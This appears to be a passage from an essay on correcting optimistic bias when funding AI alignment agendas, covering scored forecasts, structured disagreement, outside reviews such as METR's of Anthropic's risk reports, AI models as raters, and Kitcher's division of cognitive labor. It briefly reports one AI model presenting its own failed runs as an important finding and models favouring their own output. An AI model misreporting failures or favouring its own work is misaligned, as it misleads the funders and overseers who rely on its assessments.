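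For alignment agendas, the main difficulty is deciding which past projects are similar enough to compare. Suppose 60% of past attempts to improve a model's score on a safety test succeeded, while 10% of attempts to build a mathematical theory of intelligence did. A researcher who wants to find deceptive systems by reading their internals could argue for either comparison, and if she is hopeful, she will probably find the first more convincing. The funder could limit this bias by having someone with no stake in the agenda choose several comparison groups before anyone looks up their success rates.

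There is no base rate for aligning a superintelligent system, the goal that matters most, and rates for smaller goals can go out of date as AI agents take over more of the work.

### Scored forecasts of dated milestones

Researchers can build their own base rates by forecasting milestones and scoring their forecasts. Ruth might write down an 80% chance that by 30 June 2027 her tool will find at least half of the faults another team has planted in a named model. She and the funder would also agree on who decides whether it happened.

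The funder needs a fair number of forecasts to judge whether a researcher is too optimistic. Suppose Ruth gives 80% to each of five milestones and reaches three. Even if 80% was the right probability for each, she would reach three or fewer 26% of the time. If she gives 80% to each of 20 milestones and reaches 12, the same success rate, the chance of reaching 12 or fewer is only 3%, and the funder has good reason to think that Ruth is too optimistic. This assumes the milestones are independent. If all 20 depend on one piece of code, they are closer to a single forecast.

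Scoring may not make researchers less optimistic, since it didn't make the football fans less optimistic. But a funder can still use the scores to correct researchers' forecasts. The clinical investigators gave their treatments an average 60% chance of showing a significant benefit, and 43% did. Roughly halving the odds of every forecast would have removed most of that excess, turning an 80% into 67% and a 40% into 25%. The forecasts would stay in the same order, which matters because the investigators had some idea of which trials would succeed.

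If grants depend on the scores, researchers will have a reason to propose easy milestones or give deliberately low probabilities. They may also drift towards problems with clear milestones, the habit Wentworth criticised. Another team could choose the milestones, but a good record on them would still be weak evidence about the final goal, as with MIRI's early progress on its mathematical questions.

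### Structured disagreement

Two experts with opposite hopes can also work together. They agree on a question, explain their estimates, look for an experiment that would change both their minds, and commit in advance to what each result would mean. An arbiter they both trust settles disputes. Kahneman and Klein's paper on expert intuition came out of a collaboration like this, and they agreed on much more than they had expected.

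Suppose Ruth gives her agenda a 60% chance of success and Omar, a sceptic, gives it 20%. They agree on a test that her tool would pass 80% of the time if the agenda can work and 30% if it can't.

| | Before the test | If the tool passes | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Omar | 20% | 40% | 7% |

Ruth and Omar would still disagree after either result, but Ruth could no longer dismiss a failure by calling the test unfair, and Omar could no longer dismiss a pass by calling it easy. The procedure therefore guards against biased readings of new evidence but doesn't change their different starting points.

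Those differences can be very hard to reduce. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, and had them spend weeks on each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median stayed at about 0.1%. Such exercises may be more useful for finding out why people disagree than for getting them to agree.

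They also can't correct a hope that both sides share. If Ruth works on interpretability and Omar on debate, they may argue fiercely about which agenda is better while both overestimate the chance that anything will work.

### Outside raters

Outsiders have less reason to want an agenda to succeed, but they usually know less about it. Lack of a stake doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have.

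A recent safety review shows what outsiders can add. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

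Anyone who compared only the two conclusions would have missed this disagreement. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because they couldn't do enough damage, their safety record is weak evidence that its alignment methods work, and the models may not stay safe as they improve. Anthropic has a stake in those methods, so it may have rated them more highly because it hoped they worked. But METR may just require stronger evidence, and one review isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

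The review also shows how much outsiders depend on what insiders tell them. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risks of AI systems automating research. The reviewers again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with this access, much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, according to METR's *Independent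 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so other people can't fully check METR's judgment.

Outside reviewers may have their own reasons to be generous, such as having friends at the company or needing its permission to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, METR has disagreed with Anthropic, finding in its review of the company's February risk report that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion.

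Independence also helps less when there is no agreed way to measure what is being rated. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so auditors have little to check a company's claims against. Outside raters of alignment agendas have the same problem. They can check whether a tool found the planted faults, but, like insiders, they have to rely on judgment to estimate its chances against a far more capable system.

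### AI models as raters

AI models have no careers or grants to protect, and they can read far more papers than any human reviewer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell which of two research ideas performed better on a set of benchmarks. They took the pairs from conference papers. One pair, for example, might be two ways of getting a model to break its rules. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended.

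On ideas about language processing, the system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while human experts managed 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, so it probably wasn't just repeating memorized results. General-purpose models that hadn't been trained on thousands of past results, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, so that training made the difference.

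The experts' score is worrying for anyone who relies on researchers' intuitions about what will work. But the task was hard, because both ideas in a pair had usually been good enough to publish. Experts may be much better at recognising hopeless ideas, which rarely appear in conference papers.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Such models could help a funder choose between two methods for catching the same planted faults. They can't yet be trained this way to compare interpretability with agent foundations, because no leaderboard ranks the two. A model trained on published papers may also reproduce their authors' enthusiasm.

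AI raters have also shown biases. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did worse on open-ended tasks that involved judgment than on clearly defined ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

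*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model may simply favour text that looks like what it would have written, which need not resemble human wishful thinking, but the effect on a funder could be the same. As AI agents propose more alignment research, a model that rates the proposals may favour those that it or a similar model wrote. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, reviews its misalignment assessment, and readers shouldn't count that review as an outside opinion.

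AI raters do have one advantage over human raters, because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of what an earlier copy read. A funder can show one copy a plan with a description of the agenda's benefits, and another copy the same plan without it. If the feasibility estimates are consistently higher with the description, the description is influencing them, and the funder can measure by how much.

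### Why a field might want stubborn researchers

All these corrections aim to make each researcher's estimate more accurate. Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community of accurate individuals can still spread its effort badly. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently strong arguments that no force could move continents, but a few of them, including Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, and the theory turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if it was unreasonable at the time.

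He models this with two methods for solving the same problem. Each extra person raises a method's chance of success, but by less than the person before. Suppose that with n researchers, agenda A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and agenda B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). However many people join, A's chance stays below 50% and B's below 30%. The table shows what ten researchers could achieve if the two agendas succeed or fail independently.

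| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 49.9% | 15.0% | 57.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 49.6% | 26.3% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 49.2% | 28.1% | 63.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

If all ten researchers correctly believe that A is the better agenda and work on it, the field has a 50% chance of success. If three of them overrate B because they are attached to it, and work on it instead, the chance rises to about 63%. The tenth person on A adds only 0.05 percentage points to A's chance of success, while the first person on B adds 15 points to B's.

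Ambition could have the same effect as attachment. Suppose a successful agenda brings a prize, and everyone working on it is equally likely to win. When all ten are on A, each has about a 5% chance of winning, and the first to move to B would have a 15% chance. People should keep moving until three are on B. At that point someone on A has a 7.1% chance and would have 7.0% after switching, so nobody gains by moving. Kitcher concludes that a community of selfish researchers can do better than one whose members care only about the truth, and adds that perseverance, loyalty and personal investment may help too.

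### When stubbornness doesn't help

The gain from splitting up depends on how the two agendas' chances of success are related. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, which would raise the field's chance of success to 76% with seven people on A and three on B. But if both agendas rely on human judges, for example, B might succeed only in cases where A would too. The three people on B would then add nothing, and the field's chance would be 49.6%.

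Some agendas may also need many people before they make any progress. Kitcher considers this case with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If each agenda needed all ten researchers to reach its full chance of success, seven on A and three on B would have only about a 43% chance between them, compared with 50% for ten on A. One stubborn researcher would then be wasting her time, but a laboratory director who brought her whole team to a neglected agenda might not be, if one team were enough for it to make progress.

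The model also assumes that researchers know each agenda's chances and how many people are working on it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of researchers' rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg describes his and Ryan Muldoon's critical work on this model and a related one. In alignment, people disagree about nearly every number that goes into the model.

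### Spreading effort without inflated beliefs

A funder could get the same benefit without anyone fooling themselves. She could hire three people to work on B and tell them that it probably won't succeed. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science can distribute researchers among methods, so a field need not rely on an invisible hand. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and allows that someone who cares about the community's success could choose to pursue the less promising idea.

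Inflated beliefs can also do harm when they barely change who works on which agenda. Suppose everyone thinks B's maximum chance of success is 60% when it is really 30%. They would put five people on each agenda, and the true chance that at least one succeeds would be 63.4%, almost the same as for the best split. But they would believe it was 78%, which could affect whether a company waits for better methods before it builds a more dangerous system.

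People might not work as hard on B if they knew its true chances. If the three researchers on B did 40% less work, the field's chance of success would fall from about 63% to 60%, so most of the benefit of splitting up would remain. If they left the field, the chance would fall to 50%.

No study appears to have measured how alignment researchers respond to more realistic estimates, but we have some reasons to think they would keep working. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024 even though it considered them very unlikely to succeed. The students in Park and colleagues' basketball study tended to act on their hopeful predictions rather than their likelihood judgments, so an honest 26% for B need not stop anyone from working hard on it.
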